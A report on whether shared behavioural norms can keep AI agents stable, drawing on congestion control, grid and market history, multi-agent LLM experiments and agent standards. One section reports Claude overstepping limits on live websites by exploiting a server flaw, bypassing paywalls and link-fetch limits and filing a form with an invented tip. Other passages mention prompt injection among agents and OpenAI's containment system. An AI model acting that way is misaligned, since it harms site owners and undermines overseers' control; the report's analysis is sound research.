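Five conditions seem to account for most of the difference between norms that held and norms that did not.

- People can measure the shared quantity. Grid frequency is the clearest example, because one number describes the balance of a whole continent. Exchanges lack this condition. There is no agreed measure of how much selling a market can absorb, and trading volume proved a misleading one in 2010.
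- Every system receives the warning signal. Unlicensed radio lacks this condition, since a device may detect nothing near a microwave receiver that it disturbs, and Wi-Fi and LAA respond to different signals. On exchanges everybody receives the price, but a fall can make programs sell more.
- The required response is simple enough to test. An inverter's power reduction and a radio's random wait both pass this test. Trading algorithms do not, because their effect depends on competitors' secret programs. New congestion control algorithms are a borderline case, and Duke and Fairhurst give almost no pass marks for them.
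- Somebody can identify the device and its owner. Exchanges do this for each order. The internet and unlicensed radio mostly cannot, and German technicians sometimes struggled even to identify the model of an inverter in front of them.
- Somebody can isolate an offender in time. An exchange can do so within seconds, and a grid operator can disconnect a large plant but not a million rooftops. Radio regulators have to find the transmitter first. Internet providers could block a sender but seldom try, partly because they cannot easily tell which one is at fault.

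These conditions help explain whether people follow a rule, but a bad rule can satisfy all of them. Germany's 50.2 Hz cut-off had a perfect signal and a simple response, and it was a problem because systems obeyed it.

The internet is the hardest case to fit, because it has lacked the last two conditions since the 1980s and has still avoided another general collapse. Only part of its norm has survived. Senders still back off when the network is badly overloaded, which keeps them from wasting their own packets. The stricter rule, to use no more bandwidth than TCP would, mainly protected other people's traffic, and large companies dropped it once they had a faster algorithm.

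## What AI agents do when they share a limited resource

People wrote every reaction that the internet's rules now govern, such as halving the congestion window after a lost packet. A learned controller gets its reactions from training. The trainer chooses practice conditions and a reward, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a lot of that reward. Whether the controller shares the resource well with others depends largely on whether those others appear in the practice conditions or the reward. Congestion control has the longest record of such training, at more than a decade, and the field already had norms when researchers began training senders.

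### Learned congestion control

*TCP ex Machina* (Winstein and Balakrishnan, 2013) described Remy, a program that searches in simulation for rules that tell a sender how to change its window. A designer specifies which networks to expect and how to weigh speed against delay. On simulated networks of the expected kind, Remy's rules beat algorithms written by people. A follow-up, *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control* (Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues, 2014), examined what happens when the designer's expectations are wrong. Preparing for a thousandfold range of link speeds reduced performance surprisingly little. The number of senders on the link and the aggressiveness of competing traffic mattered much more, and a designer usually knows neither.

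Later senders used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, trained a small neural network called Aurora. It observes recent changes in delay and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged, and then raises or lowers its sending rate. Its reward is

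10 × throughput − 1000 × delay − 2000 × loss

with throughput in packets per second, delay in seconds and loss as a fraction. One more packet per second is therefore worth 10 milliseconds of extra delay, or half a percentage point of extra loss. Nothing in the formula counts harm to other senders, and Aurora practised alone on each link.

Aurora coped with many links outside its training range. Sharing a link with TCP looked harder, and training against TCP might not have helped. TCP senders follow a norm of backing off after each loss, which protects the network but also frees bandwidth. Jay and colleagues warned that a sender trained against them could learn to exploit this norm by causing losses on purpose.

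Two later designs borrowed from existing algorithms. Orca, which Abbasloo, Yen and Chao presented in 2020, runs CUBIC and has a neural network multiply CUBIC's window by a factor between a quarter and four at regular intervals. CUBIC still reacts to losses in between, but changes that large can still make Orca behave badly. Sage, from the same group in 2023, learned from recordings of 13 algorithms in the Linux kernel, including some recordings made on links shared with CUBIC.

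More recent work tries to make the result easier to check. In late 2024, Yang, Saxena and colleagues proposed C3, which adds formal verification to training. A verifier computes bounds on what the neural network can do over a range of inputs, and the training rewards networks whose worst case is acceptable. This covers conditions that were not simulated, but only for properties someone has written down. A property such as "cuts its window when delay is high" is much easier to write down than "does no more harm to a CUBIC flow than another CUBIC flow would".

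*Congestion Control System Optimization with Large Language Models* (He, Gottipati and colleagues, 2025) describes using language models to rewrite the code of BBR. The best version performed up to 27% better than the original in emulated tests. The result is ordinary code, which engineers can read and the IETF could in principle review. The 27% measures only the sender's own performance, so such an algorithm would still need to pass the tests that BBRv1 failed, which measure the effect on neighbouring traffic.

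No learned sender has displaced CUBIC or BBR on ordinary web servers. The evidence therefore comes mostly from simulators, emulated links and small trials.

### Seven small models and one resource

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), physicist Neil Johnson of George Washington University tested a more general case, in which seven agents competed for a resource with room for one to six of them at a time. Johnson had in mind devices such as hospital monitors sharing a wireless channel or electric cars at a charging site, each running a small language model without a reliable internet connection.

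In each round, every agent either tries to use the resource or holds back:

1. The agent's language model sees a list of digits, which are the numbers of agents that tried in recent rounds, and predicts the next digit.
2. A program outside the agent adds up the probabilities of all the digits that would fit within capacity. The result is the model's forecast that there will be room.
3. The agent's disposition, a number from 0 to 1, modifies the forecast. At 1 the agent follows the forecast, and at 0 it does the opposite.
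4. A weighted coin toss decides whether the agent tries.

If the forecast is 70%, an agent with a disposition of 1 has a 70% chance of trying to use the resource, and an agent with a disposition of 0 has a 30% chance. If the resource can serve all the agents that try, each of them scores a point and the others each lose one. If too many try, the scores are reversed. The agents never learn the resource's capacity or how many other agents there are.

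Johnson compared five levels of agent sophistication. At the first level, identical agents tossed a coin with a preset probability. At the second, identical models adjusted their dispositions according to their scores. The third used six different models, one of them twice, with fixed dispositions, and the fourth let those dispositions adjust. At the fifth, the models could also sense one another and form groups. The models had between 124 million and 410 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Johnson calculated the results for the first two levels from formulas and ran each test of the other three with 500 rounds and 20 random starts.

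When capacity was below about half the population, the first level overloaded the resource least and the second most. The fourth and fifth also overloaded it often. Above half, the order changed, and the fourth and fifth levels had almost no overloads. The change still occurred near one half when Johnson repeated the test with 11 and 15 agents.

Johnson attributes the failures to the size of the blocs that act together, because the variation in demand grows with the sum of the squares of the bloc sizes. At the fifth level, the seven agents usually split into blocs of three, three and one, so this sum is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. It would be 49 if all seven acted as a single herd and 7 if they acted independently. Groups therefore helped when capacity was scarce, because they broke up larger herds, but hurt when it was plentiful. In the tests with 15 agents, groups cut overload by 11.9 percentage points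 when capacity was 40% of the population and raised it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67%.

### The preset access rate

Johnson presents the result as a warning about sophistication, but the first level also had an advantage that has little to do with simplicity. Each of its agents tried to use the resource with a probability equal to capacity divided by population, so on average they asked for exactly what was available. One of Johnson's tables describes these agents as identical language models, but according to the methods section each makes an independent random choice with this probability. Whoever set the probability had to know both the capacity and the number of agents. In effect, the first level had a shared rule, while agents at the other levels had to learn how to behave from experience.

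The starting dispositions of the more sophisticated agents also matter. They were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so they averaged one half. If all seven models make the same forecast, the agents that follow it and those that oppose it cancel out, and the expected number of attempts is 3.5 whatever the capacity, the same as if each agent tossed a fair coin.

| Capacity | Overload if each tries with probability capacity/7 | Overload if each tries with probability 1/2 |
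|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

*Share of rounds in which more than the permitted number try, calculated from the binomial formula for seven independent agents.*

The right-hand column looks a lot like Johnson's sophisticated populations. With one unit of capacity, the fifth level overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, and with plenty of capacity it almost never did. The columns also cross between three and four units, close to half the population. Adjustment could have moved the dispositions away from their starting values, but Johnson reports that the average number of attempts at the fifth level stayed around three or four even when capacity was higher. Much of the crossover may therefore come from demand that did not follow capacity, which coin flips alone can produce.

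The low overload under abundance came with lower use of the resource. If five units are available and three or four agents ask, part of the resource is idle. The preset rate uses more of it but overloads it in about a third of rounds. Comparing overload alone therefore favours the population that asks for less.

With one unit of capacity, the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time at the fifth level, which Johnson describes as individuals profiting from collective failure. But under this scoring, agents win an overloaded round only by holding back, and at most 8.5% of rounds were not overloaded. These agents must therefore have earned at least about 90% of their wins by correctly predicting an overload and going without the resource.

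The preset rate is vulnerable to devices that ignore it, which the experiment did not test. Suppose one of seven devices sharing a single-unit resource always tries to use it. That device is served whenever the other six hold back, which happens in 40% of rounds, compared with about 6% if it had followed the rule. The other six are never served. The rule therefore needs enforcement, as on the internet.

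A preset rate also has to match the ratio of capacity to population. In Johnson's example of a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations, the preset rate gives an overload of 32%. If 14 cars arrive with the rate still set for seven, the overload rises to 81%. Johnson says the ratio can be known before any device ships. That may be true in a hospital ward, but it is rarely true of a charging site and never true of the internet, which is why internet senders use backoff.

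### Larger models in groups of three and four

Commercial models did no better in a companion experiment. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested six, including GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models had overtaken all six by late 2026. The title refers to the El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe. Each person must decide independently whether to go to the bar, which is pleasant only when it isn't too crowded.

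Three or four agents played for 30 to 100 rounds, sharing a resource that had room for one or two of them per round. They knew the capacity and the number of players, so they could have worked out the preset rate. Their instructions gave them personalities, such as cautious, optimistic or contrarian. With four agents and room for two, the larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. Four agents tossing fair coins would overload it in 31.25% of rounds on average.

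The personalities had an even greater effect. In groups of three with room for one, where the preset rate gives 25.9%, the results were:

| Personality of all three agents | Overloaded rounds |
|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Trend-follower | 81% |
| Optimist | 89% |

Two short sentences in the instructions changed the result from about as good as the preset rate to almost constant overload. Whoever writes an agent's instructions may influence the group more than whoever trains the model, and each owner writes their agent's instructions separately.

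The comparison between large and small models is the weakest part of the study. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that personalities and methods of adding randomness differed between runs, so model size may not explain the gap. Their figures also conflict if they describe the same runs. Of three agent types, they assign 19 of the 20 large-model agents from the four-player games to one that contributes to overload in an average of 20.6% of rounds, the lowest rate along with that of the cautious type. But when four agents overload a resource with room for two, at least three of them must have tried to use it. If that happened in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent contributed in at least 54%.

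The study also judged the agents by a different goal from the one they were given. They were told to win as often as possible, and an agent could win by staying away from an overloaded resource. With three agents and room for one, the average number of winners is highest when each agent tries half the time, which overloads the resource in half of the rounds. That explains some of the excess in the groups of three, though not 81% or 89%. It explains none of the excess in the four-player games, where the preset rate is also half.

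In the study, randomly flipping 15% of agents' final decisions did more to keep them from making the same choice than randomness in how the model worded its answers. A random delay for car chargers works because it also randomizes the decision itself.

### Language models managing a commons

In these games the resource resets each round, but a commons such as a fishery can run out. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave five language-model agents a simulated lake with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month every agent decides how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes. The agents can talk to one another between catches.

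If five agents each take 10 tonnes a month from a lake holding 100 tonnes of fish, the remaining 50 double to 100 and the fishery lasts forever. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 and then to 40, and the lake is empty in the third month. Of the 15 models tested, all but the most capable usually exhausted the resource, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. To succeed, the agents had to talk to each other and work out how the group's catch would affect next month's stock, which most of the models could not do. They did significantly better when prompted to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. The prompt works a little like a behavioural norm, because each agent can apply it alone and arrive at the same limit.

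These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well do the arithmetic correctly, but better reasoning does not guarantee cooperation. In the 2025 study *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had agents contribute to a common pot that benefited everybody, with the option of paying to reward or punish others. Some ordinary language models kept cooperation high, but models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often contributed little and relied on the others' contributions.

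Communication between agents also has mixed effects. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 agents that could message one another formed social groups and showed a motivation to go to the bar that their instructions had not given them. According to Mori and Johnson, attendance settled slightly above capacity, and the agents behaved more like people than like players solving a puzzle. That is a milder failure than 72.5% overload, but communication may not be the reason, because the two experiments differ in many other ways.

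### What a handful of agents cannot show

Three or four agents are a poor guide to thousands. If *N* agents each try with probability *p*, and any two of their decisions have a correlation of *ρ*, then

variance of demand = *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

With four agents, a correlation of 0.1 between their decisions raises the variance of total demand by 30%, which would be hard to detect in a 100-round game. With 100 agents, the same correlation makes the variance almost 11 times larger. If each agent tries to use the resource half the time, demand typically strays from its average of 50 by about 16 instead of 5. Many real agents will run on the same few models, and the correlation between their decisions matters most, but none of these experiments measured it for a large population.

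Larger groups may also behave in new ways. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that no existing system combines individual objectives, common rules, real autonomy and a large population. Their example is a turn-taking rule that may work among a few agents but fail among many, once some learn to get ahead by flooding the channel with messages. Richer simulations exist but are still small. Fortune (2026) describes one with ten agents in each world, where the agents had more than 120 tools and lived under common laws against theft, property destruction and deception.

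The simplest games also leave out most of what has made norms work elsewhere. Nobody can identify an offender, penalise it or cut it off. An agent can only try to use the resource or hold back, and can't ask for less, wait longer or go somewhere else. The games show how language models behave without a norm, and the fishery prompt comes closest to testing one.

### Claude on live websites

Evidence from live systems is scarcer and concerns individual agents. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company, which makes the Claude models, described what Claude had done on real websites while staff were testing or using it. It sorted the actions into four groups:

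- running commands on somebody else's server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- reaching data that a website had restricted to people with a token or to those who paid a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's own tool for fetching web pages

In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one form with an invented tip went to the Philadelphia police, and that Claude queried a state agency's database without paying. Anthropic rated the real-world impact as minimal.

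For shared environments, the workarounds matter more than the size of the damage. An internet sender slows down when a packet is dropped. A refused request or a fee could be a similar signal to an agent, but Claude, pursuing a task, often treated the refusal as an obstacle. The use of link shorteners resembles a program opening five connections to get around a limit on one. If thousands of agents running on the same model found the same workaround, a website could receive requests from all of them at once, although this did not happen in these cases.

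The report does not show how common the behaviour is. Rijo notes that it gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts Anthropic examined, and that nobody outside the company has verified the cases. Anthropic was still searching its records, and had switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such actions. At least one outsider, the operator of a link-shortening service, had noticed something and contacted the company.

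The cases also provide little evidence about how groups of agents behave. In a set of more serious incidents, Claude attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic found that each incident involved a single copy of the model, which did not try to coordinate with others. Agents can interfere with one another without coordinating, as the solar farms in West Murray did, but investigators who read one agent's transcript at a time would probably miss this.

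## Existing standards and proposals for AI agents

In about two years, AI companies have largely agreed on how agents connect to tools and to one another. They have agreed on much less about how fast a connected agent may act, or what it should do when a service is overloaded.

### Protocols for tools and for other agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is mainly a format standard. Before it, a developer who wanted an agent to use a calendar, a database and a payment service often had to write a separate connection for each. Under MCP, each service runs a small program called a server, which lists its tools and the inputs they accept. The agent sends a tool's name and inputs in a message, and the server returns the result in a standard layout.

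*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) compares protocols for AI agents, such as MCP, with those of the early internet. It cites a count of more than 70,000 likely MCP servers by February 2026, 15 months after MCP's launch. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of hosts. MCP servers now offer more than 170,000 tools. OpenAI has supported the protocol since March 2025.

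Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, connects agents to each other. An agent publishes a description of what it can do, and another agent can then send it a task, follow the task's progress and collect the result.

Correct message formatting does not stop an agent from sending a thousand messages a second. MCP has some brief rules on behaviour. Its 2025 editions required servers to limit how often agents call their tools, recommended that the calling program give up on a request after a set time, and included a message for cancelling a request in progress. They left the size of the limit to each server's developer, and such a limit protects only the server that sets it. Fifty servers that pass requests to the same booking system could all stay within their limits and still overload it. A2A also has a cancel request, but it is much weaker than a kill switch because the receiving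 agent may decline it, for example if the task cannot be interrupted.

### Robots.txt and "too many requests"

Since 1994, site owners have used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines, which parts of a site to avoid. The IETF made this practice a proposed standard in 2022, as RFC 9309. A compliant crawler finds the group of rules that applies to it and follows the "allow" and "disallow" lines. Compliance is voluntary, and the standard states that the rules do not control access. It is unclear whether an agent that opens one page at its user's request counts as a crawler.

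RFC 9309 does not limit how fast a crawler can send requests. Some sites add an unofficial "crawl-delay" line, which specifies how many seconds a crawler should wait between requests, but some crawlers ignore it. Even if every crawler complied, a fixed delay would have the same weakness as the preset access rate in Johnson's experiment. A ten-second delay limits one crawler to 8,640 requests a day, but 500 crawlers would still send a total of 50 requests a second.

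The robots.txt standard has one rule for server trouble. If a crawler cannot fetch robots.txt because the server is failing or does not respond, it must treat the whole site as off limits, whereas a missing file leaves the site open. An overloaded server that fails to return the file can therefore reduce crawler traffic, but crawlers may rely on a saved copy for up to 24 hours, so the reduction can take a day.

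The IETF set up a working group on AI preferences in 2025 to extend this approach. Its drafts would let a publisher state, in robots.txt or alongside a page, whether others may use the content for purposes such as AI training. These rules would cover use of the content after collection and would not affect how much load the collecting program puts on the site.

The web's closest equivalent to a congestion signal is the 429 "Too Many Requests" status code, which the IETF defined in 2012 in RFC 6585. A server sends it to a client that has made too many requests in a given time, and may add a Retry-After header giving the number of seconds to wait. The server decides how to identify clients and count their requests. It may also drop connections instead of replying, because under very heavy load even sending refusals uses up capacity.

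TCP's rule has two parts, a signal and a required response to it. The web has standardised the signal but only loosely standardised the response. The IETF's current text on Retry-After describes how long a client "ought to" wait, which is weaker than the "MUST" in TCP's rules for senders. It has no rule for a client that is refused repeatedly, though many programming libraries add exponentially growing waits. An agent that writes its own script to reach a website may not use such a library. In some of the cases Anthropic described, Claude met a restriction and worked around it.

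Agents can also synchronise when a server suggests how long they should wait. Suppose a server refuses 1,000 agents in the same second and tells each to wait 60 seconds. If they all wait exactly that long, they return together and the server refuses most of them again. If each adds a random extra wait of up to 60 seconds, about 17 return per second. RFC 6585 does not require this random delay, though British law requires car chargers to add one by default.

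### Signed requests and agent identity

A website can limit or penalise an agent only if it can tell whose it is. Programs normally identify themselves with a name that anyone can copy. Web Bot Auth, a method that an IETF working group took up in 2025, replaces the name with a digital signature. The agent's operator publishes a public key on its website, the agent signs each request with the matching private key, and the receiving site uses the public key to check the signature. A 2025 draft for describing such agents includes fields for the expected request rate and for whether the agent responds to the 429 reply. The operator fills in these fields itself, so they are only its own claims about how the agent will behave.

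Signatures identify only the agents whose operators choose to sign. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, point out that companies can issue identities to agents on their own platforms but have no reason to issue them to other agents. People who run agents on their own computers have no such issuer. The report suggests that a standards body could run one with government money, similar to Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates that secure websites. No standards body has taken this on.

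Withdrawing an identity is also difficult, because there is no reliable way to notify everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Current systems make credentials expire quickly, which suits short tasks better than agents that run for months. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, want authorisation itself to be revocable, so that an agent's permissions can change with its observed behaviour and the current risk. This would be a graduated sanction of the kind Ostrom found in long-lasting commons, provided the change reaches the services the agent uses.

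The AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced in February 2026, also focuses on identity. According to Bucknall and colleagues, by October NIST had supported a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and a request for comments on the security of AI agents. Neither document is a standard. The initiative's stated aims are trusted adoption of agents and American technological leadership, and it works with industry-led protocols. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has also begun developing standards for agents.

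| Standard or programme | What it mainly settles | Relevant rule on rate, backoff or stopping |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Format of requests to tools | Servers must limit calls, by an amount they choose (2025 editions) |
| A2A | Format of tasks passed between agents | Cancel request, which the other agent may decline |
| Web Bot Auth | Proof of who sent a request | A draft lets operators declare their own rate |
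| Robots.txt | Which pages crawlers should avoid | Treat the site as closed if its server is failing or does not respond |
| AI preferences | Permitted uses of content | None |
| "Too many requests" reply | Signal that a client has exceeded a limit | Suggested waiting time, optional for the server |
| NIST initiative | Identity and security, so far through consultation | No standard yet |

### Who decides

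Bucknall and colleagues conclude from the internet's history that adding security to a widely used protocol is slow and expensive. The IETF published the standard for encrypted web connections in 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted connections by default. Encryption spread only after Let's Encrypt made certificates free, browsers began to warn users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required encryption for federal sites.

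MCP already shows signs of the same problem. Its first method for registering clients with restricted servers required a lot of work from the servers' developers, and researchers found it flawed on 96.6% of the servers they tested. The November 2025 edition switched to another method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would still work. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP are present, though they do not claim to have measured one.

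A backoff rule might be easier to add later than encryption was. Encryption requires new software at both ends of a connection, but an agent that waits after a refusal works with any server, just as the repaired TCP of 1988 worked with older hosts. Developers could also include a sensible default waiting rule in MCP's official software kits, which would spread it to software built with them. In April 2026 the security firm OX Security reported that a weakness in how those kits launch local servers had spread this way to every server built on them. Anthropic replied that application developers were responsible for guarding against it.

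The second lesson is about who may change the protocols. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund that Anthropic set up with OpenAI, Google and others. A2A joined in August 2026. The fund's charter allows at most eight members in the top tier, currently AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. The next tier shares one board seat, and the lower tiers have none. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter.

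The move did not change MCP's leadership. Two lead maintainers hold ultimate authority for life, and nobody can remove them. The IETF, by contrast, has no formal membership. Ten regular participants, drawn at random, choose most of its leaders, usually for two-year terms. Participants can petition to have a leader removed.

Bucknall and colleagues do not treat the IETF as a model democracy. Critics accuse it of letting companies steer its work through their employees, and the most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32–42% of its draft standards between 2010 and 2019. Bucknall and colleagues also do not find that anyone has abused their power over MCP, and they accept that a small group might improve security faster than an open one. A small group could also be faster to adopt a limit on how quickly agents act. But that limit would bind the companies that sell agents and tools, and those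 companies hold nearly all the seats in the group that would decide on it.

### The Gradient Institute's three tiers

Reid and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal for how agents should behave towards each other. They sort deployments by the least common governance that binds any two interacting agents:

- Under **singular governance**, one organisation runs every agent, as when an insurer builds its own system for processing claims. It can impose any rule it likes.
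- Under **federated governance**, several organisations put agents into a shared setting, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules. Each controls only its own agents, so the agreement or the platform has to control the rest.
- In **open environments**, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Rules apply only to those who volunteer for them.

An organisation can move to another tier without meaning to, because its tier depends partly on other people's decisions. For example, a company may design a help desk for human customers, but once a customer sends an agent to ask the questions, the company no longer governs every agent in the system.

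For open environments, the report recommends agent-level circuit breakers, which are hard limits on how many actions an agent takes in a given time, how often it calls tools, and how much of a resource it uses in total. The owner can set them without anyone else's consent, and they work whether or not the model complies. Like a trading firm's position limits, they are performance-based requirements. The report gives no figures and says that choosing thresholds is difficult.

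Counting per agent has the same weakness as counting per connection on the internet, because one person can run many agents. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. If every agent could make 60 requests a minute, the average owner could make 5,280. Reid and colleagues also mention limits for a group of agents working together, which would help if an owner's agents declared themselves as a group.

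In shared settings, Reid and colleagues want the platform to enforce the limits, because an organisation whose agents hold back will lose out to others whose agents don't. The platform could ration a resource or charge for it. It could also watch total demand and respond in steps, first slowing everyone's requests and eventually pausing the whole system. The report recommends keeping trigger levels secret so agents cannot exploit them. Secrecy would prevent the kind of rush that China's published trading thresholds caused in 2016, but it would also stop builders from testing their agents against the limits in advance.

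The report's example of instability is an energy market in which many households use agents to find the cheapest supplier. When one supplier cuts its price slightly, many agents switch to it at once. The supplier raises its price to cope with the demand, the agents all leave for the next cheapest, and the cycle repeats. The agents act together because they read the same prices and reason about them in similar ways. The report proposes a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, and monitoring that can slow or pause switching.

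The delay could make things worse if designers copied it carelessly. It gives people time to intervene, but if every agent waits for the same period, they still switch together and act on older information. Acting on old readings was part of what made the water level swing in the shared tank. Having each agent wait a random time and then check the price again would avoid both problems.

The report is an analytical framework that presents these controls as options for organisations to choose from. Its interviews with companies suggest that the problem was still rare in mid-2026. Few organisations deliberately connected agents to one another, and agents that dealt with customers mostly had narrow tasks, though agents could still affect each other through shared documents, calendars and code.

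### Stopping agents with and without a common owner

In 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution ran a workshop in Paris that led to the foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*. The paper calls for action in five areas: standard agent identities and model registries; tests of how agents behave among other systems; reporting of incidents before they spread; incentives such as liability, insurance and purchasing standards; and continuous monitoring with automated containment that acts as fast as the agents do.

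These proposals would help meet two of the conditions that norms in other fields have needed: an identifiable owner and a way to isolate an offender in time. None of the five headings is a rule for what an agent should do when a resource runs short. The identity work is the furthest along, since several groups are already writing standards. Containment is harder because it requires someone with the power to stop other people's agents.

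OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system the company built to contain its own models, which can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. *Control Room*, also from OpenAI, explains that the system tracks every research workload that runs a model, including the agents used in training and testing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that monitoring models check what a job is doing and send its number to the control system if it should stop. The job needs permission each time it asks the model for more output, so its next request fails. The system temporarily stores permissions to save time, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds that OpenAI is trying to remove. If the control system breaks down or someone tampers with it, all the jobs it covers lose permission until it recovers.

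This design avoids several of Knight Capital's mistakes, since it blocks new actions as well as current ones and does not depend on engineers finding the bug first. It is slow by market standards, as Knight's router averaged about 50,000 trades every 35 seconds. It works because OpenAI owns the models and controls every job that the system can stop, which puts it in the first of the Gradient Institute's tiers. The system does not cover even OpenAI's public services, which the company handles with separate procedures.

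No comparable switch exists for agents from different companies. According to Reid and colleagues, a single operator cannot halt a failure that spreads through shared registries, identity services and marketplaces. Several operators would have to stop their systems together and then undo changes in registries that none of them fully controls. No standards body has brought them together to plan this, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator from claims over the interruption if it triggered the halt.

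## Whether behavioural norms can keep learned agents stable

OpenAI can halt its own research jobs because it owns all of them. Agents with different owners would need shared rules instead, like those for internet senders and solar inverters. The argument that such rules could keep agents stable has five premises:

- Instability comes from the combined effect of many systems' actions, so a rule about actions can work whatever is inside each system.
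- The shared resource shows how heavily loaded it is, and every agent can respond in a way that relieves it.
- A test can establish that an agent responds in this way, and the agent goes on doing so after the test.
- Somebody can identify an agent that breaks the rule and restrict it, so that its owner does not profit.
- Agents that follow the rule do not all act at the same moment.

The premise about combined effects is the most likely to hold for learned agents. The seven pumps would have made the tank swing whether an engineer or training had determined their settings, and grid operators already accept inverters whose programs they cannot read. Whether the other four premises hold depends on the environment, and they fit best when a single service is overloaded.

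### Ten thousand agents and one service

Suppose that 10,000 agents use an online service and always have a request waiting. The service can do 1,000 units of work per second. Serving a request costs 1 unit, and refusing one costs 0.1, because the service still has to receive it and reply. When more requests arrive than the service can handle,

served = (1,000 − 0.1 × arriving) / 0.9

If every agent retries every second, 10,000 requests arrive each second. Refusing them takes all 1,000 units of the service's capacity, so it serves nobody. If the agents wait ten seconds on average, 1,000 requests arrive each second and the service can serve them all. The table shows what happens when some agents ignore this rule and keep retrying every second.

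| Rule-breakers | Requests per second | Served per second | A rule-breaker is served every | A complier is served every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | – | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1,900 | 900 | 2 seconds | 21 seconds |
| 5,000 | 5,500 | 500 | 11 seconds | 110 seconds |
| 9,000 | 9,100 | 100 | 91 seconds | 15 minutes |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | never | – |

When half the agents ignore the rule, each rule-breaker gets ten times what a complier gets, but still does slightly worse than it would if every agent complied. No rule-breaker has a reason to return to the rule on its own, because its wait would rise from 11 seconds to 110.

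But if the service can recognise the rule-breakers and refuse all their requests, compliers get full service however many others break the rule. This is because refusing a rule-breaker uses 0.1 units per second, the same as serving a complier once every ten seconds.

The waits have to be random, or all 10,000 requests could arrive in the same second. They also have to adapt to the number of agents. If the population grew to 100,000, a ten-second wait would again bring 10,000 requests per second and nobody would get through. If agents doubled their wait after each refusal, four refusals would take them from 10 seconds to 160, which is long enough, without anyone telling them how many others there were.

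Real services can often refuse requests with less work. If each refusal took 0.001 units, refusing even 10,000 requests per second would waste only 1% of capacity. But agents also waste capacity when their tasks fail partway. According to *HiveMind* (2026), a coding agent's session consists of dozens of calls to a model, each dependent on the last, and the agent typically cannot recover when one fails. If a task needs 30 calls in a row and the service refuses 10% of calls at random, only about 4% of tasks finish. The service then spends most of its time on tasks that fail, much as internet links carried packets that a slower link later dropped.

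Limiting how many tasks start is a familiar remedy for this problem too. *CONCUR* (2026) applies TCP's increase and decrease rule to the number of agents that may run at once on a system serving a language model. This limit rises step by step while the system's shared memory has room and falls when the memory fills up, and the system pauses some agents and resumes them later. A fixed limit did not work well because each agent's need for memory varies as it switches between generating text and using tools. In both designs, one scheduler decides for all the agents. These designs show that the internet's method suits this kind of load, but independent owners might not accept it.

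### Load, prices and information

An agent learns much the same thing from a refusal as an internet sender learns from a lost packet. But many other shared environments have no single quantity that everybody could try to hold steady. *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an electric car whose battery controller restricts charging to prolong the battery's life, while the controller in the wall charger maximises charging power because electricity is cheap. Their owners gave the two controllers incompatible targets. Neither is overloading anything, and a backoff rule would not determine which should give way.

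Shared information is harder still to protect. Reid and colleagues describe how one agent can add a fabricated fact to a common record, where other agents treat it as real until it becomes the accepted version. Limiting the number of messages would not help much, because a single false entry can be enough. They also cite a study of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow. That is about seven an hour on a site with more than a million agents, far too few to trigger any rate limit.

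### Model updates

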